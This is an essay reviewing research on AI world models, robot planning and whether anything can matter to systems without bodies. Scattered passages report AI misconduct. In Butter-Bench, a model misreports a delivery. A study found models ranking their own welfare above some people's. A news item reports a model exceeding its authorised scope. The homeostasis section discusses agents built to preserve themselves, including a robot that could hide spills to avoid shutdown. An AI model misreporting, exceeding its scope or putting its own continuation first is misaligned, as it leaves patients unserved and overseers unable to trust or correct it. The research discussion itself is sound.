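The copies trained on normal movement scored highest, even though they couldn't keep a ball in a box. Copies that had never seen anything move usually lost a moving ball within about a second, but scored almost as well. Even training on scenes in which objects never stayed in one place raised the score, perhaps because it adapted the predictor to simple animation. For these models, the IntPhys score doesn't indicate whether the predictor keeps hidden objects. This casts doubt on the 98% from Garrido and colleagues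 as evidence of object permanence. It doesn't refute that evidence, because Xie and Alanwar tested other models and their version of the scoring method didn't reproduce the published scores.

The score of 1.00 also calls for caution, because the test used the same animation program as the training and a high score was to be expected. When Xie and Alanwar put natural video behind the box, the belief was still between 0.85 and 0.97. But on IntPhys 2, the trained predictor scored 51–54%, no better than before. The training also made the predictor keep filling a ball into the earlier gap for well over a second, even when the final frames showed that no ball was in the row.

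Objects hidden in real hands were harder to track than objects hidden in boxes. Xie and Alanwar took videos of people opening and closing their hands and digitally added a coin. Once a hand closed, the encoder's output kept almost no information about the coin, so training only the predictor could not be enough. A predictor trained that way learned the shortcut that a hand which once held a coin still holds it, and it predicted the coin would be there even when someone had visibly taken it away. Similarly, if it had seen the carer stir the medicine into the tea and then pour the tea down the sink, it would still predict that the medicine was in the cup.

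Training the encoder as well, with examples of removed coins, fixed this for people it had not seen in training, but that test had only four clips, two of which showed a coin being taken away. The model's IntPhys score also fell to about 30%, well below chance, which suggests that the added training damaged something else.

All the main results come from one family of models and one simple type of animation. Xie and Alanwar did not compare the two versions of an event using natural video of objects going out of sight, or test the variant of V-JEPA 2 that takes a robot's actions as input.

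### Generating what happens next

A model that generates video can be tested more openly, because people can watch what it produces. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 programs that each produce endless variations of one animated event. The events include objects passing behind things, sitting in moving containers, meeting barriers, losing their support and colliding. The resulting benchmark, WROP, has 1.5 million training examples and 300 test questions. For each question, a model gets a written prompt and the first half of a video, and has to generate the second half.

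In one example, three cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front cup. The turntable makes half a turn, which takes that cup to the back. Seedance 2.5, a commercial model, generated the turn correctly but then revealed the ball under the cup now at the front. It had kept the ball in the same part of the scene instead of moving it with its cup. In another example, a ball rolls towards a barrier with a hole half as wide as the ball. Seedance and the two models that raters liked best all showed the ball passing through.

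Zhang and colleagues also trained their own model, PWM-WROP, on the 1.5 million examples. It started from a later Cosmos model and has 16 billion parameters. Twenty people then compared pairs of videos from 14 models without knowing which model had made each video. PWM-WROP came third, just behind Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, which tied for first.

Those two models recreate the whole event from the prompt, using the first half of the video as a reference. PWM-WROP ranked first among the four models that continue the video from where it stops. The ratings imply that people would prefer its video to one from the next-best of the four about 78% of the time.

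Its results by type of task suggest that it had learned more about hidden objects than about contact. It ranked first when a screen covered objects that stayed still, third when objects were in containers and eighth for collisions. But these rankings are rough, since there were only 361 comparisons between different models, with as few as 36 for some of the six types of task.

The ratings also don't show how often any model was right. The raters judged whether objects persisted, how well a video matched the prompt and how natural it looked, and they could prefer one of two videos that both got the physics wrong. PWM-WROP had also trained on the same 150 events used in the test, with different details. A model that has seen 10,000 versions of the turntable event may have learned only about turntables. Finding out whether it learned that contents move with their containers would require a test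 with new kinds of event. Zhang and colleagues didn't include the original Cosmos model in the comparison, and they accept that they can't attribute the whole gap to training.

### Permanence from well-chosen scenes

These failures show that a model can train on more than a million hours of video, predict much of it well, and still not learn that an object in a box stays there when the box moves. The training rewards only good predictions, and in most videos a model can predict most of a hidden patch from its surroundings. The failures don't show that a model needs a body. To show that, researchers would have to train a similar network through its own actions and find that it succeeded where the passive one failed.

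The box exercise, however, shows that a network can learn to keep track of a box's contents without having a body or acting. It learned this in 3,000 steps from scenes that people had designed. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that for agents that learn from recordings, the choice of recordings mattered as much as who made them. But the designers of the box exercise already knew that objects stay in boxes, and they wrote an exercise that a network could do well only by learning this. A child gets no such exercise, though it may get something similar before birth if Wood and colleagues are right that waves of activity in the retina prepare an animal's brain for objects that move continuously.

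The trained networks applied the expectation much more narrowly than the chicks did. Chicks raised among objects that broke the rules still looked for a hidden object where it had disappeared. What the networks learned was tied to their training scenes. For example, they could keep track of a ball that had stopped but not one that rolled. An agent with similar limits might keep track of things hidden in boxes but lose track of the medicine as soon as the carer hid it in her hand, unless its training had also included hands.

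These tests also don't measure whether the models could predict the effects of their own actions, such as what would happen to the tea if they turned the box over. A causal world model has to do this too, but the models in these tests only watch or continue events that someone else set up.

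## What robots and learned environments show

A robot has to predict the effects of its own actions. To decide whether to tip a box, it must compare what will happen if it does and if it doesn't. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks language models lack this ability and that training on more text won't give them it.

### LeCun's proposal

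LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed an alternative. In his design, an encoder compresses what the agent senses into a representation. A world model then predicts the next representation from the current one and a possible action. The agent tests plans in the world model before it moves and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to its goal. V-JEPA and LeJEPA come from this line of work.

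In 2026, Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion to build world models. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he told a conference in June that building better language models could be one path, but "it's kind of a slow way". The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that language models will probably become more useful for writing code, but that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all".

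Part of LeCun's argument is about data. In July, he argued that a small child learns more about the world just by looking around than even the largest language model can learn from everything written on the internet (reported in Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Watching doesn't require acting, so this isn't an argument for bodies. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, describes the challenge for AI as learning to understand the world and to act "largely by observation". So LeCun thinks agents need a causal world model and can learn most of it passively.

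### Objections to the design

In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) agree with LeCun that an agent should try out actions in an internal model, but dispute five of his claims about how to build and use one.

LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, compared with roughly 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text used to train a large language model. Xing and colleagues reply that most of the child's bytes are redundant. An hour of video of a quiet kitchen contains little more information than its first minute, but one sentence can record something the video could not show, such as a patient's bad reaction to a medicine last year. They propose training models on text, video, sound and touch together.

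LeCun also wants the world model to use continuous numbers instead of tokens, so that an agent can improve a plan by small adjustments. Xing and colleagues prove that sequences of tokens can preserve any distinction, however fine, and that longer sequences do this more efficiently than larger vocabularies. For example, to distinguish a million heights of tea, a system could use a million different tokens, or it could use sequences of six digits. Xing and colleagues recommend using both tokens and continuous numbers.

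LeCun also objects that a model that generates one token at a time will eventually go wrong. If each step had a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, only 37% of 100-step predictions would avoid one. Xing and colleagues answer that LeCun's own design feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors build up too. Assran and colleagues list this among the limits of their system. But an agent often doesn't need an exact prediction. For example, it may be easy to predict whether a mug of tea will spill, even though nobody can predict every ripple in it.

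The most technical dispute is about what a network should be trained to predict. LeCun's method, latent prediction, trains it to predict a compressed version of the next observation. Xing and colleagues object that this requires penalties to stop the network from giving every observation the same representation, and that these penalties are hard to tune. They would also make the network reconstruct the next observation itself. Under certain assumptions, they prove that a model that predicts the next observation well must also predict its compressed version well, but that the reverse doesn't hold. *PAN* (2025), which describes a system based on their ideas, uses this theorem to defend reconstruction against LeCun's complaint that it wastes effort on details.

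I doubt the theorem settles this, because LeCun wants a model to leave out details such as steam, and any model that does so will reconstruct the picture badly.

Deciding which details a model can safely leave out is the harder problem for both sides. Latent prediction tends to drop whatever the network can't predict, while reconstruction gives most weight to whatever fills most of the picture. Such models can therefore miss details that matter a great deal to the patient, such as a sudden spill, which is hard to predict, or dissolved medicine, which is invisible.

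LeCun would have the agent search for a plan each time it acts, while Xing and colleagues would have it practise inside the world model beforehand. Researchers have built systems of both kinds.

### From watching video to moving an arm

Assran and colleagues built a robot controller, V-JEPA 2-AC, that searches for plans. They first trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. This stage does not teach the network what a robot command does.

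They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The predictor learns to predict the representation of the next frame from the representation of the current frame and the gripper's position and next movement. The recordings included both successes and failures, with no labels for which was which or what the operator was trying to do.

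To give the robot a task, someone supplies a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup in its new place. The encoder turns the photograph into a list of numbers, z_goal. For each possible action *a*, the predictor works out what the camera would show next, and a program measures how far this is from the goal:

distance(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁.

Here *z* is the current representation, *s* is the gripper's position, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose each representation had only two numbers (the real ones have about 360,000) and the goal was (4, 1). If the predictor gives (1, 1) for moving left, (2, 3) for lifting and (3, 1) for moving right, the distances to the goal are 3, 4 and 1, so the robot should move right.

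The program samples 800 possible movements, keeps the best, samples new ones close to those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot then makes one movement of up to about 13 cm, takes another picture and plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the recordings. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a goal directly into movements. Octo had learned to imitate more than a million recorded robot attempts, then trained further on the full collection that V-JEPA 2-AC's 23,000 recordings came from. Each figure below covers 20 trials.

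| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did better with far less robot data, but the two systems differ in both their training data and how they choose actions, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. A comparison with Cosmos has a similar problem. After training on the same robot recordings, Cosmos never managed to pick up an object and place it. But it generates video so slowly that it evaluated only a tenth as many movements per round as V-JEPA 2-AC, and it still took four minutes per action, compared with 16 seconds.

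The results still count against the claim that a system must act to learn what actions do. V-JEPA 2-AC learned this entirely from data from people controlling a robot. The problem in the door game hardly arises here, because a command moves the arm the same way whatever the operator knew when giving it.

People did some of the work, though. For picking and placing, they worked out the order of the steps and gave the robot a picture of each, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. Assran and colleagues say that longer plans are difficult because errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. LeCun and others have since worked on hierarchical planning, in which a system first chooses intermediate goals and then the movements between them. *CriticJEPA* (2026) cites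 two such papers.

The planner would also struggle with a mug in a closed box. In the formula above, each prediction starts from the current picture and gripper position, with no record of earlier pictures. If the robot had just seen someone put the mug in one of two identical boxes, it would therefore make the same plan whichever box that was. This weakness is separate from V-JEPA 2's tendency to lose hidden objects when it fills in a video.

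### Practising in a learned environment

Dreamer 4, an agent from Google DeepMind, practises before it attempts a task. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) had it look for diamonds in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. They need a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond.

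The agent had to learn from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. Hafner and colleagues first trained a network to predict each new frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. They then trained the same network to predict what players did on 20 labelled tasks and when the players succeeded. Finally, the agent practised inside the learned environment. It chose actions, the network generated the resulting frames and rewards, and reinforcement learning made successful actions more likely.

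Two details of this training address problems that arose in earlier experiments. First, the part of the network that predicts frames doesn't receive the agent's task as input, so it has to base its predictions on the agent's actions. If it were given the task of delivering tea safely, and most recordings with that label ended with a full mug, it might predict a full mug even if the agent ran. Second, Hafner and colleagues trained this part on a representative sample of recordings, because a sample with too many successes would have made the learned environment predict success too often. Chen and colleagues' passive agents had gone wrong by practising for rewards that their world models wrongly predicted.

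In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It found diamonds in 0.7% of games, or about seven. No earlier agent trained only on recordings had found any. A fixed series of prompts helped Dreamer 4 by specifying which item to pursue next.

Hafner and colleagues also let a person play inside the learned environment. The person could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, but only five in the large version of Oasis, an earlier learned environment. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, it soon added large structures that nobody had built. In recorded games, a few blocks are often the start of a building, so Oasis may have been predicting what players usually do next instead of the effect of what this player did. Chu and colleagues' test of intervention sensitivity is meant to detect this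 kind of error.

### How long a learned environment lasts

Dreamer 4 generates each frame of its simulated Minecraft from the previous 9.6 seconds. If a player puts a torch on a wall, turns away and comes back 20 seconds later, nothing in the network's input shows that the torch was there. Items in the player's inventory also sometimes change for no reason. The real game records every block, so an agent can forget the torch and still find it on the wall, but a learned environment has to retain that information itself.

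Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a much wider range of scenes from written descriptions and lets people move through them. According to the company, the scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes, and the model can recall what it generated up to about a minute earlier. Its only controls are camera movements and a general-purpose "interact" button, so it offers less control than Dreamer 4, and Hafner and colleagues couldn't include it in their comparison. They also say that models of this type still struggle with the precise physics of objects.

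Genie 3 has a longer memory, while Dreamer 4 can represent the effects of a wider range of actions in one game. A carer's round of tea and medicine might take an hour, which is longer than either model's memory lasts.

### What language and video contribute

Engineers usually build a vision-language-action model by taking a network that already handles images and text and training it to imitate recorded movements. They hope it will apply what it learned from text, such as that a mug should stay upright. But imitation only requires it to predict what the operator would do, not what would happen as a result.

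Some newer networks, often called world-action models, predict both the next frames and the next actions. Dreamer 4 works this way before it starts practising, which allowed Hafner and colleagues to compare several starting points for an agent that imitates players:

- An agent that started from an untrained network did worst of the three.
- One that started from Gemma 3, a model trained on text and images, did better and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.
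- One that started from Dreamer 4's video-prediction network did better still.

Practice inside the learned environment then brought a further improvement, to the 29% reported above.

Training on text and images helped an agent act, and training to predict video helped more. But the video-prediction network had already been trained on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft recordings, whereas Gemma 3 was trained only on the parts relevant to the tasks. The video-prediction network's advantage may therefore come partly from more training on the game. To test this, researchers would need to compare Gemma 3 with a network trained on general video and then on the same Minecraft footage as Gemma 3.

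In another experiment, Hafner and colleagues tested how much recorded actions add to video. They trained networks on all the video but included the players' actions for only some of it. They scored how closely each network's generated frames matched real ones, with 0% for a network trained without actions and 100% for one trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, networks reached 53% on one measure of image similarity and 75% on another. With 100 hours, they reached 85% and 100%.

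The knowledge also carried over to new places. Minecraft has two other dimensions that look very different from the ordinary world, one full of lava and the other full of black towers. The network had seen actions only in the ordinary world and video without actions from the other two, but it still reached 76% and 80% in those dimensions.

This supports LeCun's view that a system can learn most of how the world behaves by watching, and needs relatively little data about actions to use that knowledge. But the measures compare whole images, so a network could score well and still get a small but important event wrong, such as whether a few drops of tea left the mug.

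None of these agents practised on a real robot, so the results don't show how much that would help. Even a little practice might help, as it did for Chen and colleagues' passive agents. Working with real objects would expose errors in the learned environment that practice inside it can't.

### A language model in charge of a robot

Robotics companies often split the work between a language model, which decides what to do, and a vision-language-action model, which works out the movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the language model's part. It used a wheeled robot with a camera and a map, simple enough that the model only had to choose commands such as "drive", "rotate", "take a photo" or "go to this point on the map".

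Sharrock and colleagues had six language models use a robot to deliver butter in a building. Each model made five attempts at the whole delivery and at each of five parts of it. Three people also did each task once, controlling the robot through a web page with the same tools as the models. They didn't know the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
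| Find the packages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds butter | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until someone takes the butter | 20% | 0% | 67% |
| Plan a route in several stages | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 27% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the six models. When the recipient had left the place marked on the map, none of the models ever detected the absence and asked where the recipient was. They also rarely waited for someone to take the butter. Grok 4 once reported that it had delivered the butter, then returned to its charger six seconds later.

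Claude Opus 4.1 completed the route-planning task in 60% of attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues think this was chance. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of walls, and the robot sometimes got round the corner after repeated failures.

The models also lacked basic information about the bodies they were controlling. One tried to drive its robot down stairs until the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. That limit was easy to state, but nobody could list every such limit for a more complicated robot. A model that learned from its own movements might discover them, but it would need a place to practise where it could fall safely.

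The people also saw the building only through a screen, so their results show that the controls weren't the main problem. The models may still have failed for reasons other than a lack of bodily experience, because people differ from language models in many other ways. Developers have released much stronger models since October 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best current models could do with the same robot.

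### Whether robot training helps elsewhere

If a body is important for understanding the world in general, a model that learns to control one should also get better at other tasks, such as following a story about a mug or predicting an unfamiliar physical event. There seems to be no good test of this yet.

Butter-Bench comes closest. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google adapted for reasoning about robots, scored 27%, compared with 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This doesn't show that the extra training did harm, because the difference is only four of 30 attempts and Gemini ER may be a smaller model. Google hasn't said which version of Gemini it started from, and Gemini ER responds about as quickly as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Butter-Bench also tests a robot, so even a clearly higher score for Gemini ER would not show that the training helped outside robotics.

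The V-JEPA 2-AC results leave the question open too. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder before training on 62 hours of robot recordings, so the recordings could not change how it represents video. The Dreamer 4 results concern transfer in the opposite direction, from text and images to action, because Gemma 3's training on text and images helped an agent act in a game.

A proper test would compare three copies of one model. One would practise with a robot arm, another would learn from recordings of that practice, and the third would get an equal amount of extra training on ordinary video and text. Researchers would then give all three the same new problems, without a robot, about hidden objects, moved containers and the effects of unfamiliar actions. If the first two copies both did better than the third, that would show that robot data help even when a model learns only from recordings.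 If only the first did better, the benefit would have to come from controlling the arm, and researchers could then test whether controlling a simulated arm worked as well.

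## Whether anything can matter to a system without a body

A robot could pass every test of finding, carrying and delivering things, and whether the patient gets her medicine might still not matter to it. The question is hard partly because people use "matters" in at least three senses. Something is relevant to a task if it affects how to do the task. It is valuable to people if it makes their lives better or worse. It is at stake for a system if the system's own condition, such as its ability to keep working, depends on it.

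For the carer, the three usually occur together. The medicine is the reason for her task, the patient needs it, and she would feel dreadful if she spilled it. They can occur separately for a robot told only to take the box to another room. The width of the doorway is relevant to the task, though nobody's life goes better because of it. The medicine is valuable to the patient, but the robot could tip out the tea on the way and still complete the instruction. If the robot later damages its battery by letting it run down, the robot is worse off, even though the task is over and the patient has had her tea.

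### The frame problem

In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, a difficulty with using logic to reason about actions. A program has to be told what each action changes and also what it leaves unchanged. Moving a box changes the location of the mug inside it, but not the colour of the walls or the day of the week. A program with 20 actions and 1,000 facts might need almost 20,000 statements about what stays the same.

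Programmers can avoid most of these statements with a general rule that a fact stays the same unless something is known to change it. But philosophers also use the name for a wider problem that the rule doesn't solve. Moving the box might wake the patient, block a fire exit or put the tea out of reach of someone in a wheelchair. To decide which side effects to think about, a program apparently has to consider every possible one, if only to dismiss it, and the possibilities are endless.

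Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that no algorithm can completely solve this wider problem. An algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has already defined the possible facts and actions, as in chess. Organisms live in a "large world", where nobody has defined these or can list everything that might be relevant, and where relevant things share no property that an algorithm could look for. A smell of gas, a loose floorboard and an allergy could each matter to someone carrying tea, but they have little else in common.

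Rules of thumb don't solve the problem either, because the agent has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can choose a rule, and that requires knowing which features are relevant. If an algorithm first searched for the relevant features, that search would need limits, and setting them would require another search, and so on for ever.

Jaeger and colleagues think organisms avoid this because they have goals of their own. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, so some things are good for it and others bad. A nutrient and a toxin are both relevant to a bacterium, because the nutrient would sustain it and the toxin might kill it.

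The argument about endless searches is weaker than it looks, because it would also apply to organisms if they had to decide what to consider before doing anything. Jaeger and colleagues accept that evolution can settle much of this in advance, since an organism inherits responses that worked for its ancestors. Training can do the same for a network. Once a network has learned to respond to a smell of gas, it doesn't have to search through everything else it might have responded to. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that people framed the problem by choosing the training data and the objective. That is often true, but it only concerns where the system's goals came from. A computation might still be able to pick out what is relevant to those goals.

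They also accept that an algorithm can mimic the process, and claim only that algorithms can't capture it *in its entirety*. People don't notice everything relevant either, and an imitation that reliably noticed the patient's allergy would be good enough for her.

### How trained systems pick out what is relevant

Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to the next layer's activations. The network calculates a score for each token and turns the scores into weights:

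weight = e^(score) / (sum of e^(score) over all the tokens).

If the scores are 4 for "medicine", 1 for "mug" and 0 for "wallpaper", the weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Training adjusts how the network calculates the scores, without anyone writing a rule that medicine is more relevant than wallpaper. A different question about the same story can produce different weights.

However, attention can only weigh what is already in the input. Lampinen and colleagues' network learned to experiment on only the five variables that a cue marked as relevant, but the researchers had chosen all ten variables it could select from. In Butter-Bench, where nobody had listed what could go wrong, no model noticed the recipient's absence and asked where to find them.

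Jaeger and colleagues would expect this sort of failure, but it doesn't show that an algorithm can't do better or that a body would help.

### Preferences in language models

An agent that notices a spill still needs to rank it as worse than a scuff. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models rank outcomes consistently. They described two outcomes at a time, had each model choose one, and tried to fit all its choices to a single scale. A model that prefers a treated patient to an unbroken mug, and an unbroken mug to an unscuffed box, should also prefer the treated patient to the unscuffed box.

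Larger models were generally more consistent. Some of their rankings were disturbing, including ones that put the model's own welfare above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense.

Others doubt that such rankings are stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the values models express can change a great deal with the format of the question. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If researchers ask it about a spill and a scuff in both orders, it will pick each half the time and look indifferent between them, even though it hasn't compared them. A question that allows only two answers can also make a slight leaning look like a preference.

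These studies measure how a model ranks outcomes in its answers. Researchers can compare that ranking with what patients want, which helps show whether the model represents what people value. The studies don't show that anything is at stake for the model. After it answers, it works the same way whichever option it chose, even if one option describes someone shutting it down.

A model's actions may also fail to follow its stated ranking, and competence doesn't guarantee the right priorities. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's public release, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

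### The argument from homeostasis

Homeostasis means keeping internal quantities, such as temperature or energy, within the limits a system needs to survive. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has argued since the 1990s that human reasoning depends on this regulation of the body. On his view, feelings are how a mind experiences the state of life in its body. Someone who is dangerously short of water feels thirsty, rather than just registering a low reading, and water matters to them.

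In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) point out that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are. They propose using advances in robots made from soft materials to build machines that have to maintain themselves. Such machines might gain something equivalent to feelings, which would motivate them and let them evaluate their own behaviour. Under the right conditions, they might come to care about what they do.

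If a language model gets the dose of a medicine wrong, its parameters don't deteriorate and it can answer the next question just as well. Developers may later train it to avoid the mistake, but the model doesn't need to avoid it to keep working.

Paolo and colleagues argue that language models make things up because they lack a "grounded sense of care". In their view, a system that doesn't care about the truth can't correct what it knows or seek valuable new information. They therefore want agents that prioritize their own continued existence and their ties with people, and that learn the value of truth as a result.

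One of their own examples suggests that this might not work. They consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models are, partly because these systems survive only if they hold people's attention. They admit that such systems can also feed addictions and spread harmful content. These systems have an incentive to hold attention whether or not what they show is true. Similarly, if people switched off a care robot whenever it reported a spill, it would last longer by not reporting spills.

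Ma and Narayanan respond to the homeostasis argument by saying that survival is just one difficult, long-lasting goal. Surviving takes intelligence because the physical world is complicated and keeps changing, but another goal could also take intelligence if both it and its digital environment were complex enough. Feedback from that environment could make some outcomes count as better than others. They also accept that an "uncaring" algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent.

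That is a good answer to the claim that intelligence requires a struggle to survive. But it doesn't cover the third sense of "matters", because an algorithm could protect the tea perfectly without caring about it or having anything at stake.

### Reward as a return to balance

Homeostatic reinforcement learning makes survival a source of feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides which outcomes earn a reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) instead calculate the reward from the agent's internal state.

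Each internal quantity *h* has a set point *h\**, its ideal value. The agent's "drive" *D* measures how far all the quantities are from their set points:

D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m).

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after).

With *n* = *m* = 2, the drive is the straight-line distance. Suppose a robot's charge is 3 units too low and its motor temperature is 4 units too high, on scales that make the two comparable. Its drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If it recharges by 3 units, only the temperature is off and the drive falls to 4, so the reward is 5 − 4 = 1. If it then recharges by another 3 units, its charge is 3 units too high, so the drive goes back up to 5 and the reward is −1. Whether the same amount of electricity is good or bad for the robot depends on its current charge.

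The exponents determine how much more a need matters as it grows. If an agent's only need is energy and it receives one unit of food, then with *n* = *m* = 2 the reward is 1 whether the agent is five units short or two. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive is the square of the shortage, so the reward is 5² − 4² = 9 when the agent is five units short and 2² − 1² = 3 when it is two units short.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its internal state as close as possible to the set points over time, provided that it gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose one agent's drive goes from 5 to 3, then to 1, and stays there. Its rewards are 2, 2 and 0. A second agent's drive goes from 5 to 9, stays there, and then drops to 1, so its rewards are −4, 0 and 8. If all rewards count equally, both totals are 4, although the second agent spent most of the time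 in a dangerous state. If each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, the totals are 3.8 and 2.48, so the safer agent gets more reward.

An agent can also learn to act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, apparently because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents trained on the homeostatic reward learned to do the same without a physical body, since their "temperature" was only a number in a program.

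### Networks with something to lose

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) object that earlier artificial systems with homeostasis only kept certain numbers within a range because a designer had labelled them "homeostatic", and that the systems' operation did not depend on those numbers. Man and colleagues instead built an image classifier whose learning rate, which sets how much it changes after each example, was at risk.

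The network learned to recognise handwritten digits. Every hundred images, it could "ingest" or reject the digit it had just seen. Ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raised the learning rate, and ingesting one from 0 to 4 lowered it. To decide, the program tested both options on recently seen images and ingested the digit only if that improved the network's accuracy. A network that misread a digit could therefore damage its own ability to learn.

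Man and colleagues then kept swapping the labels, for example calling every zero a "nine" and every nine a "zero". When they did this every hundred images, the accuracy of a network with a fixed learning rate fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. When the labels didn't change, the homeostatic network did slightly worse than the one with a fixed rate.

The experiment needed no body, and it may not have needed the vulnerability either, because testing two learning rates on recent images and keeping the better one is a sensible way to adjust any network. The network might have done just as well if the digits hadn't affected it and a program had simply tested a higher and a lower rate. The controls had either a fixed rate or one that changed at random, so they can't rule this out. Man and colleagues also say they didn't compare their method with standard methods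 of adjusting the size of learning steps.

### Caring about someone else's hunger

A system that has something at stake might still neglect what is valuable to others. Yoshida and Man (2025) tested this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, using simulated agents in a setup inspired by experiments in which monkeys shared food through a mesh.

In the simplest version, one agent has food and its partner has none. Each is either well fed or hungry, and a well-fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step unless it eats. The agent with the food can eat it or give it to its partner. Its drive is about 0.05 when it is well fed and 3.00 when it is hungry.

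When the agent's reward depended only on its own drive, it rarely passed food, even when it could observe that its partner was hungry. Yoshida and Man then added half the partner's drive to the agent's own. The agent learned to share, and both stayed fed much longer.

Suppose the agent is well fed and its partner is hungry. Passing the food reduces the partner's drive by 2.94, and half of that, 1.47, is added to the agent's reward. Passing also gives the agent a 10% risk of becoming hungry, which lowers its reward by 0.29 on average, so passing is worthwhile overall. Without the added term for the partner's drive, passing would only lower the agent's reward, however accurately the agent could detect its partner's hunger.

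In a harder version, the agent had to fetch the food and infer its partner's energy from an outward expression. It learned to make this inference by observing how its own energy affected its expression. Pairs lasted an average of 356 steps when the agent could only observe the expression, and 2,147 when the inferred need contributed to its drive. With both, they lasted at least 2,600.

So an agent can know that someone needs something and have no motive to provide it. But Yoshida and Man supplied the motive by including the partner's need in the agent's reward. An agent with no needs of its own, rewarded only for keeping its partner fed, would presumably have shared the food too. The researchers didn't test such an agent, so their results don't show that concern for others has to develop from concern for oneself.

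Needs of its own could make an agent less helpful. If both agents are hungry, eating earns 2.94 in the short term and passing only 1.47, so the agent initially does better by feeding itself first. A care robot designed this way might stop to recharge while a patient waits for her medicine. Man and colleagues acknowledge the danger of building robots to preserve themselves, and suggest also giving them empathy.

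### What would count as a stake

None of the agents in these three studies had a physical body, but researchers have also used the method with robots. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, report that it can work in real-world systems. In *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018), a robot moved between two lamps to keep its charge and temperature within limits. But the researchers simulated both readings, because they might have lost data if the battery had really run out.

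Software could have something to lose even without a body through which to sense or act. Ma and Narayanan imagine a server agent that earns money by selling code. If this agent also had to pay for its own server, and its files were deleted when it missed a payment, its continued operation would depend on what it did. A critic could object that nothing is truly at stake in a simulation, because the program restarts when a simulated agent starves, but the restart is a choice made in designing the experiment.

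Jaeger and colleagues would probably still say that the server agent has no goals of its own. In their view, an organism's goals come from continually producing and repairing the parts that keep it alive, whereas people build and maintain the server. But a robot doesn't produce its own parts either. If things can matter only to a system that produces itself, giving a language model a robot's body would not be enough for anything to matter to it.

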